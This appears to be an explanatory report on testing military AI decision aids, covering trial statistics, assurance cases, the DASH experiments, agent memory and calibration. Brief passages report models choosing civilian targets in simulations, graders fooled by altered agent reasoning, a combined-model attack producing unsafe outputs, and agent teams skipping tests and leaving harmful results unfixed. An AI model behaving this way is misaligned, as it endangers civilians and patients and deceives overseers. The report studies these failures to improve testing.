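If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A system that missed 1 launcher in 100 or more would therefore complete 300 trials without a miss less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate. For small p, the chance of no misses is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

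Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a complication. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses a stricter convention, allowing a 2.5 per cent rather than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run by luck.

| Independent trials, no misses | Upper bound on miss rate (3/n) | Bland's stricter bound |
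|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.37% |

The launcher claim needs 300 clean trials under the first convention and 350 under Bland's. The team should choose a convention before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one it passes. The 12 launchers in the week of ordinary video would be weak evidence, because even if the system found them all, its miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

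One miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and three raise it to about 2.6 per cent. The claim would fail in both cases, even though three misses in 300 is an observed rate of exactly 1 in 100. Small tests seldom reveal a rare error. Bland calculates that testers need 229 trials for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs once in 100. With 50 trials they would probably see none.

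### Why 300 trials may count as six

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one trial does not help to predict the next. Suppose the 300 trials came from a single exercise where a drone flew past each of six launchers 50 times. The crews used the same netting, the weather did not change over the three days, and every pass showed the same fields. If the system can recognise a particular launcher under that netting, it will probably do so on all 50 passes.

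In the extreme case, where all 50 passes over a launcher must give the same result, the exercise amounts to six trials. Six trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 per cent. The actual upper limit is between 1 and 39 per cent, depending on how much the passes differed in ways that affect the software.

The effect can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined tests of language models whose questions come in groups. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. After allowing for the similarity between questions on the same passage, the standard error, a measure of how far a score might vary by chance, was three times as large as the simple calculation gave. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same precision. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10 per cent. If the launcher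 passes were as alike as the questions on the first test, 300 of them would be worth about 33 independent passes, and the bound would be about 9 per cent.

The team could not use Miller's method to measure how alike its own passes were, because the method relies on variation in scores within each group, and in a clean run the scores don't vary. The team has to judge independence from how it collected the footage.

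Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that a run of tests without failures can mislead when failures cluster. Their model has two parameters, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. If a system misses 2 per cent of launchers and its misses are independent, it has about 1 chance in 430 of completing 300 trials without a miss. If each miss instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed immediately by another, with the same overall miss rate, that chance rises to 53 per cent. The misses then come in groups separated by long stretches without any, perhaps on the day the enemy changes its netting. Salako and Zhao suggest that assessors state how much they doubt independence and then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt.

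The launcher team would gain little from more passes over the same six vehicles and much more from adding launchers, sites, crews and days, even with fewer trials in total.

### Argue from the tests to the use

Richard and colleagues observe that test evidence comes from a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures. Whoever writes the argument has to explain why each of these corresponds to real use. JSP 936 similarly requires a project that demonstrates performance outside the final operational system to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences.

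The launcher team can show from equipment records that the brigade has the same software version and camera as the testers. The conditions are harder to match, because the exercise used friendly crews, who may hide a vehicle less carefully than people who expect to be bombed. The sample was only six launchers. The team also needs to check how the testers counted misses. If they scored each video frame separately, while the watch officer receives one report per vehicle, the miss rate in the test report measures something different from the one in the claim.

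The team should ask whether the main claim could still be false if all three supporting claims were true. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive where possible, meaning that the supporting claims guarantee the one above them. Where they do not, the team has to add the missing condition and find evidence for it. In the launcher case, all three claims could hold on a normal day, but the system could still miss launchers when the enemy jams the data link and the video breaks up. The team can test the system with degraded video, or exclude jamming from the envelope and tell the watch officer.

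This part of the case is weakest for AI agents. They choose their own sources and carry memory from one task to the next, so an agent in service may no longer behave as it did in testing.

### Search for reasons the argument could fail

Engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as video of a launcher that the system missed. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that all 300 trials used the same six launchers, weakens the support for a claim without showing it to be false.

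*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out what to do with each defeater. The team gathers evidence and either refutes the defeater or sustains it. If the team sustains it, they must change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until the team has resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

The launcher team finds three defeaters. The first is a reviewer's suspicion that the testers mislabelled some vehicles, which ground survey records refute. The second, the six launchers, stands. The team borrows more launchers from two allied armies and stages 60 separate encounters over four months, changing the site, crew and concealment each time. The system finds all 60. If those encounters are close to independent, the upper bound is 5 per cent, so the team weakens the claim from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The third defeater is that enemy crews may hide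 their launchers better than allied crews do. The team cannot settle this before the fighting starts, so it records the question as a residual doubt.

Critics of assurance cases object that people who set out to show a system works will usually find that it does. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the Nimrod as an example. The objection also applies to the launcher case, because every box in its tree contains a claim the team hopes is true.

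One reply is to bring in independent reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outsiders as a good defence, but note that these reviewers usually take part only periodically, and mostly towards the end. By then the supplier may have delivered the system and the brigade may have trained with it, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault will face strong pressure to call it minor.

Another protection is to include the opposing argument in the case from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. Someone outside the launcher team would have access to the test footage and permission to stage new trials, and would try to show that the system misses more than 1 launcher in 20. This person would probably think of the netting early, because their whole job would be to look for ways to hide a launcher from the software. The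 countercase is the better protection of the two, but it works only if its author gains nothing from the system's approval.

Self-criticism can also be superficial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each doubt so that reviewers can check them. Resolving 20 weak doubts lengthens the document without strengthening the case, so the number of doubts resolved is a poor measure of confidence. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models can suggest doubts that people have overlooked. Lengthening the list this way takes little effort, but someone who knows the enemy and the equipment still has to decide which doubts are serious.

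Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, recruited from the interviewers' own professional networks, and found that peer review, defeaters and checklists were the most common ways of assessing a case. The interviews did not measure how many errors each method catches. Most participants preferred qualitative methods to those that calculate a single confidence figure for the whole case, with some reason. According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway had earlier tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several such calculations, with little success and sometimes implausible results. The 3/n rule is more reliable because it applies to one set of trials, but it cannot be extended to the doubt about enemy crews.

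### Name who accepts the remaining risk, and until when

The launcher case now has a claim of 1 in 20, 60 encounters without an error and an unresolved doubt about enemy concealment. The fielding authority, not the testers, must decide whether that is good enough. JSP 936 makes risk owners responsible, throughout the system's life, for judging whether the evidence is adequate. When one defence organisation transfers a system to another, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

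A signature under "residual risk: low" would not show what the person had accepted. The launcher entry could state that the divisional commander accepts that the system may miss up to 1 launcher in 20 within its envelope, and possibly more if enemy crews hide their vehicles better than the allied crews did. It could also state that this acceptance covers only sending second drones. The commander can then decide whether to reduce the risk, for example by having an analyst recheck vehicles parked under netting.

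Richard and colleagues recommend that any uncertainty testing cannot remove should have a named owner and defined expiry conditions. The launcher case might expire after six months, or earlier if the supplier changes the software, the brigade changes its camera, or intelligence reports a new launcher type or a new kind of netting. It should also expire if the system misses too many launchers. Three misses among 20 confirmed launchers would be a reasonable limit, since a system with a true miss rate of 1 in 20 would miss three or more only about one time in 13.

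Nobody normally checks a vehicle that the system has reported as "not a launcher", so the brigade will learn of those misses only if the commander sets aside some drone flights to inspect a random sample of such vehicles. When the case expires, staff stop using the reports to decide where to send drones until the team has revised the case and the fielding authority has accepted it again.

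## Testing the system and keeping the evidence current

The evidence in the launcher case comes from 60 staged encounters with one version of one classifier. A command system usually contains much more than a classifier, and the newest include AI agents that hand tasks to each other. Testers normally start with a single component, then test the whole system, then test the system with its users, and continue to monitor it once it is in service.

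### The test sequence

| Stage | Launcher system example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Show the classifier footage of known vehicles | Error rates on known inputs | Errors from data links, fusion and delay |
| Whole system | Drive vehicles past the drone and read the report at the watch officer's desk | Errors and delays from end to end | Whether staff act correctly on the report |
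| Human and machine together | Run an exercise with a real watch team | Quality and speed of the team's decisions | Behaviour after months of use, or under fire |
| In service | Check a random sample of reports | Performance against the real enemy | Errors outside the sample |

Test results from one stage do not automatically hold at the next. Suppose the classifier labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, the fusion software matches 95 per cent of sightings to the right vehicle, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Both will be right for about 90 per cent of vehicles. Ten such steps in a chain would all be right only about 60 per cent of the time. An agent's steps also affect each other, because each output becomes the next input. A tester therefore cannot calculate the accuracy of the whole chain from the accuracy of each step, and has to run the whole chain.

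Component tests can cover a language model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three general-purpose models chose targets. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer. These models are now old and were not adapted for military use, so the figures do not describe a current command system. But a fielding authority could use the same method when a supplier wants to replace one model with another.

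### Human and machine plans in the DASH experiments

Few public trials have scored the quality of machine-generated military plans. The main exception is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments. In DASH 1, held in April 2025, software worked out which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

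In DASH 2, held that summer, crews with software competed against crews without it to choose the right aircraft and weapon for a given target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it could choose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud.

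According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of humans. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would need 50 minutes, about three times as long as the operators took to produce their own options. For one tool, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90 per cent, so about a fifth of its recommendations failed for the same reason. When errors cluster like this, thousands of solutions to 20 problems provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials.

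In DASH 3, held in September 2025, participants had to produce complete courses of action. Six companies and one military team supplied software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's results. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were valid.

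Henley does not explain who judged the options, what the criteria were, how many were judged or whether the judges knew which came from software. The fewer the options, the less certain the 97 per cent figure is. If the best tool produced 33 options and one was invalid, its true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, even if the options were independent. With 30 invalid options in 1,000, the upper limit would be about 4 per cent.

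The comparison also favours the software. It sets the best of several tools against the human planners in general. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and adjusted the spreadsheets for its software.

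Part of this advantage would carry over to war, where staffs also face unfamiliar problems with little time. Ohlund found that people forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, while the computer did not. But a headquarters in combat is unlikely to have a company's engineers preparing its data. The result supports the claim that a well-prepared tool can outperform people who are new to a problem, but not that it would outperform an experienced staff at its usual work.

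DASH 3 also did not show whether developers had fixed the weather fault from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. Ohlund did not consider any of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The results of the 2025 experiments do not form a trend, because each experiment had a different task.

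Officials have so far reported mostly on speed and workload in the 2026 experiments. MASH, a larger experiment in May, combined tools from different suppliers. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed significantly faster decision-making but that analysis was still under way. In July's DASH, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected workload data and that their lead argued a well-designed human-machine team can free up operators' attention.

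To rely on such a trial, a fielding authority would need every tool's scores, the number of separate problems, and judges who did not know which plans came from software. It would also need a score for the plan that a crew finally chose with the software's help. One DASH 3 participant described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point, so the software's own score does not measure the plan a commander would receive.

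### Why established tests suit agents poorly

In the DASH trials, judges could score each plan as a separate output. An agent that works for weeks and changes as it goes is harder to test. Richard and colleagues examined how well existing test methods suit such agents in C2. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly by US, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. For the first three groups, they proposed ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

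| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes; they know the inputs in advance; connections to other systems stay fixed | The agent has a limited role and context; testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before carrying them out |
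| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process; evidence holds until someone declares a change; the objective stays the same | Testers can separate changed behaviour from normal variation; they can trace the change to its source; corrections reach every affected part in time |
| Composability | Components behave in the whole system much as they did alone | Testers have confirmed component results in the whole system; they can observe what agents pass to each other; they can trace a failure to its origin; they can detect behaviour that only the whole system shows |
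| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Not assessed |

A scenario in which an agent reallocates units across a theatre shows the problem with specifiability. The agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas, and to move the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Testers usually group similar cases and try one from each group. Since both proposals are unit reassignments, testers might try only the harmless one and pass the system. They also cannot list every move the agent might invent. Engineers can block any move of a screening unit that lacks the commander's approval, and testers can check that the block works, but nobody can write an equally precise rule for serving the commander's intent.

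Testers also have to examine how the agent reached its plan, which takes a lot of work. Language models can do some of the grading, but they are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite research which found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise a model grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider such grading better suited to exploration than to certification.

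The clearest scenario for stability is a change of watch at sea. An agent maintains a shared picture of the waters around a group of ships from one watch to the next. Suppose that at 02:00 it infers from a contact's speed and position that the contact is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at 08:00 sees "fishing boat" beside other contacts that a helicopter crew has identified by eye, with nothing to distinguish the inference from the observations. The agent also builds on its earlier inferences, so its behaviour can drift from what testers measured. Nobody orders a new test, because its version number has not changed. Freezing its memory would keep the test evidence valid but remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

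An agent's output can also vary when its memory has not changed. Two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem may receive different plans, so testers need repeated runs to measure the normal variation. Some published improvements may be only this variation. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

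A planning agent may give supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents whose plans are each sound but conflict when combined. For example, the supply plan may have a brigade moving on Tuesday, while the strike plan has it moving on Thursday. Testing each subagent separately would miss this composability problem. Staff officers might once have caught it when they compared notes, but now an agent combines the plans. Combining models can also weaken security. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two language models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking them separately.

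Officers find it difficult to supervise the unit-reallocation agent when it produces proposals faster than they can consider them. Approvals may then rise because the agent has improved or because approving has become routine. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. They did not assess whether people can supervise agents effectively, because this requires studies of human performance and a stable baseline for judging reliance.

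Their conclusions about the other groups also have limits. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and they chose interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments, and many of the methods they recommend come from preprints and have not been tested in C2. The argument that a version number cannot reveal a change in memory is sound without experiments, but it is unknown how often such a change would worsen a command system's judgements.

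### Teams of agents that check less

Experiments on civilian tasks suggest how teams of agents can fail. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of a project manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and treating even 27 of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445.

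The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, and the software its teams wrote caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the software its single agents wrote. That is 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A tester therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or from the same team's results on a different task.

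Much of the difference in the sepsis task came from what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. Some caution is needed because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

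Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent responsible for the finished system and able to change any part of it. In the military planning scenario, a lead agent could check that all three plans use the same dates and unit positions. Testers would have to confirm that this works, since the experiments used only Anthropic's models and no military tasks.

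### What to log

To keep the evidence current, testers need records that let them reconstruct how the system reached a judgement. The log should contain:

- the versions of the model and the other software, and the instructions in force
- every source the system consulted, with the time
- every tool it used and every message between agents
- every memory item it read or wrote
- the judgement, what the operator did with it, and the true answer if anyone later learned it

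The system should label each memory item with its origin when writing it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the origin later. The relieving officer would have learned much more from "fishing boat, inferred from speed and position at 02:00" than from "fishing boat". Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems rarely record this information.

A complete log can show which memory items an agent read before its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. To find the cause, testers have to rerun the system under controlled conditions.

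### Which changes end the validity of evidence

Engineers normally re-test software after a declared release, but evidence about a command system can expire without one.

| Change | Evidence it puts in doubt | Reasonable re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Nearly all results on the quality of judgements | All stages |
| New sensor, data source or tool | Results for every judgement that uses it | Whole-system tests of those judgements |
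| New agent, or a new division of work between agents | Results for the team, even if each agent passed alone | Tests of the whole team |
| Growth or correction of memory | Results from before the change | Comparison with a frozen copy |
| New enemy equipment, terrain or season | The match between tests and use | Fresh trials in those conditions |
| New staff or working methods | Results for people and software together | An exercise |

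Some of these changes also affect responsibility. In another scenario, an ally connects its national system to a coalition network. The certified list of connections and the account of what each nation is responsible for are immediately out of date. The coalition needs new tests and a new agreement on responsibility before it relies on the combined output.

Repeating every test after every small change would make updates impractical. Richard and colleagues point to change plans for medical devices, in which a regulator approves a limited range of modifications in advance. A military version might let a supplier correct place names without new trials, as long as the system still passes a fixed set of checks, but it would not cover replacing the language model.

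### Re-testing a system whose memory has changed

The maritime agent may still be running the approved version after three months, but with thousands of new memory items. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified, including its starting memory, and comparing the two on a sample of live inputs. Here is how that could work, with invented figures:

1. Before the system enters service, testers run the frozen copy many times on recordings of several watches. Any two runs label about 6 per cent of contacts differently, which is the normal variation.
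2. Each month, the testers copy the live system with its current memory and give both copies the same recent recordings.
3. If the two copies disagree on 7 per cent of contacts, the testers may have found only normal variation. If they disagree on 18 per cent of several hundred contacts, the live system's behaviour has probably changed.
4. The testers remove groups of items from the live copy's memory and run it again. If the disagreement disappears when they remove one week's inferences, those inferences are the likely cause.
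5. The testers find out what the disputed vessels really were, and check which copy was right more often.

The last step is necessary because a system that has learned something useful should differ from its frozen copy. If the live copy labels more vessels correctly, the testers can report an improvement and the fielding authority can accept new evidence. If it labels fewer correctly, someone has to correct its memory.

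Deleting a bad item may still leave the error in summaries, other agents' memories and tasks already under way. Testers can plant a known error in a test copy of the system, correct it and time how long it takes to disappear everywhere. If that takes 40 minutes and the operating picture updates every five minutes, up to eight updates could contain the error after its correction.

The frozen copy has to stay the same from month to month. If testers compared each month's system only with the previous month's, a drift of one percentage point a month would look like normal variation, although it would reach 12 points in a year. The method also depends on complete recordings. If the live copy queries a source that the frozen copy never used, testers may have no recorded answer to give it. Nobody has established how much change should lead to a re-test, a return to an earlier state or withdrawal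 from service, which Richard and colleagues consider a primary unresolved issue. For now, the fielding authority has to choose the limits and give its reasons.

### Who can suspend the system, and who can test it

A watch officer who begins to doubt the operational picture cannot wait for the risk owner to review the evidence. The approval should therefore allow the watch officer to stop using the system's judgements immediately, the commander to suspend the system throughout the command, and the fielding authority to withdraw it from every unit. Only the fielding authority should be able to restore the system, after seeing new evidence. Stopping should require less authority than restarting, because the person who first notices a fault will often be junior.

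These powers are of little use if the headquarters cannot work without the system. Staff need a recent copy of the picture and enough practice to maintain it by hand. Exercises can include an unannounced suspension of the system, with observers recording how long the staff take to recover and what they lose.

Re-testing also needs people, and official test bodies have few to spare. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Thirteen months later, the Pentagon announced Agent Network with a promise of rigorous testing. The office is only part of the country's testing capacity, because the armed services have their own test organisations, but the cut reduced independent oversight of their work. Britain's defence organisations also report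 a shortage of qualified people.

Agents with memory will increase the testing workload. If 30 headquarters install the same version, they will have 30 systems with different memories after a few months. If each system's monthly comparison takes a tester two days, this product will need 60 days of testing a month, or about three full-time testers.

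## Showing how confident the system is

Test results describe how a system performs over many judgements, but a watch officer has to act on the one on the screen. Many systems therefore attach a figure to each judgement, such as "launcher, 90%". In 2019 Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, wanted all information from machines to come with a "confidence factor", according to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. Maven's former director admitted that its early versions were right only slightly more than half the time. A confidence factor could have helped the users of such a system, but only if labels with higher figures were right more often.

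### What "90%" has to mean

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its judgement being right. If the launcher system reports "launcher, 90%", the watch officer should be able to assume that about 90 of every 100 vehicles given this report within the operating envelope are launchers. Testers can check this by counting how many of those vehicles are launchers.

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and scales the scores so that they add up to one, but the scaled scores are usually not reliable probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes them as at best a rough guide to uncertainty. Labels with a raw score of 0.9, for example, might be right only 70 per cent of the time. Engineers have to compare the scores with known answers and convert them accordingly before anyone sees them.

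Average accuracy describes the system as a whole rather than any individual judgement. Suppose a classifier labels 98 per cent of vehicles correctly in the open but only 58 per cent under trees. If four-fifths of the test vehicles were in the open, its average accuracy is 90 per cent, which understates its accuracy in the open and greatly overstates it under trees.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

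Staff officers already read about probability in intelligence reports, where "confidence" has another meaning. US agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which requires analysts to use a fixed set of terms when they state how likely something is. Britain has a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). British Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story.

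| US term | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
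| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An American analyst would call an attack with a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A coalition commander who received both reports might think the analysts disagreed.

Britain and the United States treat analytic confidence, the strength of the basis for an assessment, separately from likelihood. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. If a single informant reports a launcher in a village, an analyst might judge it likely that the launcher is there but have low analytic confidence, because one more report could overturn the judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could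 confuse them. Some past reports did not explain their terms at all, including, according to research by the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

A system's "90%" is a likelihood. If the screen shows it as "high confidence", an intelligence officer may conclude that the evidence is strong, even if the figure comes from one blurred frame. The display therefore needs to show the state of the evidence separately, including any old or missing data. Official guidance has not yet settled how to do this. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office maintains the probability yardstick, write guidance with standard terms.

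### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the judgements prove right. Testers measure it by grouping judgements with similar confidence and counting the correct ones. These are invented results for 1,000 vehicle labels:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 2 points too low |
| 70% | 200 | 136 | 68% | 2 points too high |
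| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points too high |
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 10 points too high |

When the system states 90 per cent confidence, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as that figure implies. With 400 labels, that gap is too large to put down to chance, provided the labels are reasonably independent. Small groups are less informative. If the system had stated 90 per cent only 20 times and been right 16 times, its accuracy would also be 80 per cent, but a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 13 per cent of the time.

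Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the table in one number. It is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of labels in each group:

ECE = Σ (labels in group ÷ all labels) × |share right − average confidence|

Here the error is (100 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. The result depends on how testers group the labels. If they put all 1,000 in one group, average confidence would be 80 per cent and accuracy 74.3 per cent, so the error would fall to 5.7 points because the underconfidence at 60 per cent would cancel part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

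The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A correct label at 90 per cent adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The 400 labels in the bottom row add 320 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.81 = 68. The other rows add 23.6, 43.6 and 57, so the total is 192.2 and the score is 0.192. A lower score is better. A system gets its best expected score when it outputs the probability it computed, so a supplier gains nothing by inflating the figures.

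### Why a calibrated system can be uninformative

If the supplier replaced every figure in the table with 74.3 per cent, the system's overall accuracy, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would improve slightly to 0.191. But the watch officer would see the same number beside every vehicle and could not tell which labels needed checking.

Useful confidence figures must also separate right judgements from wrong ones. The original figures did this only weakly, since labels given 90 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time and those given 60 per cent were right 62 per cent of the time. Engineers could correct each of the four figures to match the share of labels that were right. This would stop the figures from misleading people, but it would not make them better at separating right labels from wrong ones, and the Brier score would fall only to 0.187.

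A good score is especially easy to get when the target is rare. If 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, software that reported "not a launcher, 99%" for every vehicle would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.0099, but it would never find a launcher. Anyone given a Brier score by a supplier should ask what a constant guess would have scored on the same data.

### Why most launcher alerts can be wrong

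Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the brigade's drones, and 100 of them are launchers. The system finds 95 of these, which just meets the claim of at most 1 miss in 20. It also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 2 per cent.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported "launcher" | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Reported "not a launcher" | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

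Only 95 of the 293 alerts, or about 32 per cent, are right. The share is low because the base rate, the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, is low. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms across the 9,900 vehicles that are not launchers. The system labels 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but software that never reported a launcher would label 99 per cent correctly.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If h is the share of launchers that the system finds, f the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags and r the base rate, then:

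Share of alerts that are right = h × r ÷ (h × r + f × (1 − r))

With h = 0.95, f = 0.02 and r = 0.01, this gives 0.0095 ÷ 0.0293, or 32 per cent. The same software gives very different results at other base rates:

| Launchers among vehicles | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

The bottom row could easily describe a test, since testers add extra launchers. If engineers calibrate the confidence figures on a test set that is half launchers, the screen will show 98 per cent beside alerts that are right 32 per cent of the time in the field. They can correct the figure with Bayes' rule if they have an estimate of the current base rate. In war that estimate comes from intelligence and can change within a day, so the display should show the base rate used.

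Sending a second drone after every alert takes about three flights per launcher found, which is probably worthwhile compared with inspecting 10,000 vehicles. Opening fire on the same alerts would mean hitting two other vehicles for every launcher. The brigade's earlier claim about false alarms was also weaker than it seemed, because it allowed the system to flag 1 in 20 of the vehicles that are not launchers. That would mean 495 false alarms here, and only 16 per cent of alerts would be right.

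If the second drone's system has the same error rates as the first, makes its errors independently, and also reports a launcher, the probability that the object is a launcher rises from 32 to 96 per cent. If both systems would mistake the same fuel lorry for a launcher, the second report adds almost nothing.

Designers often accept false alarms deliberately. They set automated target recognition to flag doubtful objects so that it misses few real ones, as *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains. Many false alarms can reduce operators' trust in the system and their reliance on it. If two in three alerts are expected to be false, a watch officer who does not know this may decide after a morning of false alarms that the system is broken.

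### Confidence in a chain of judgements

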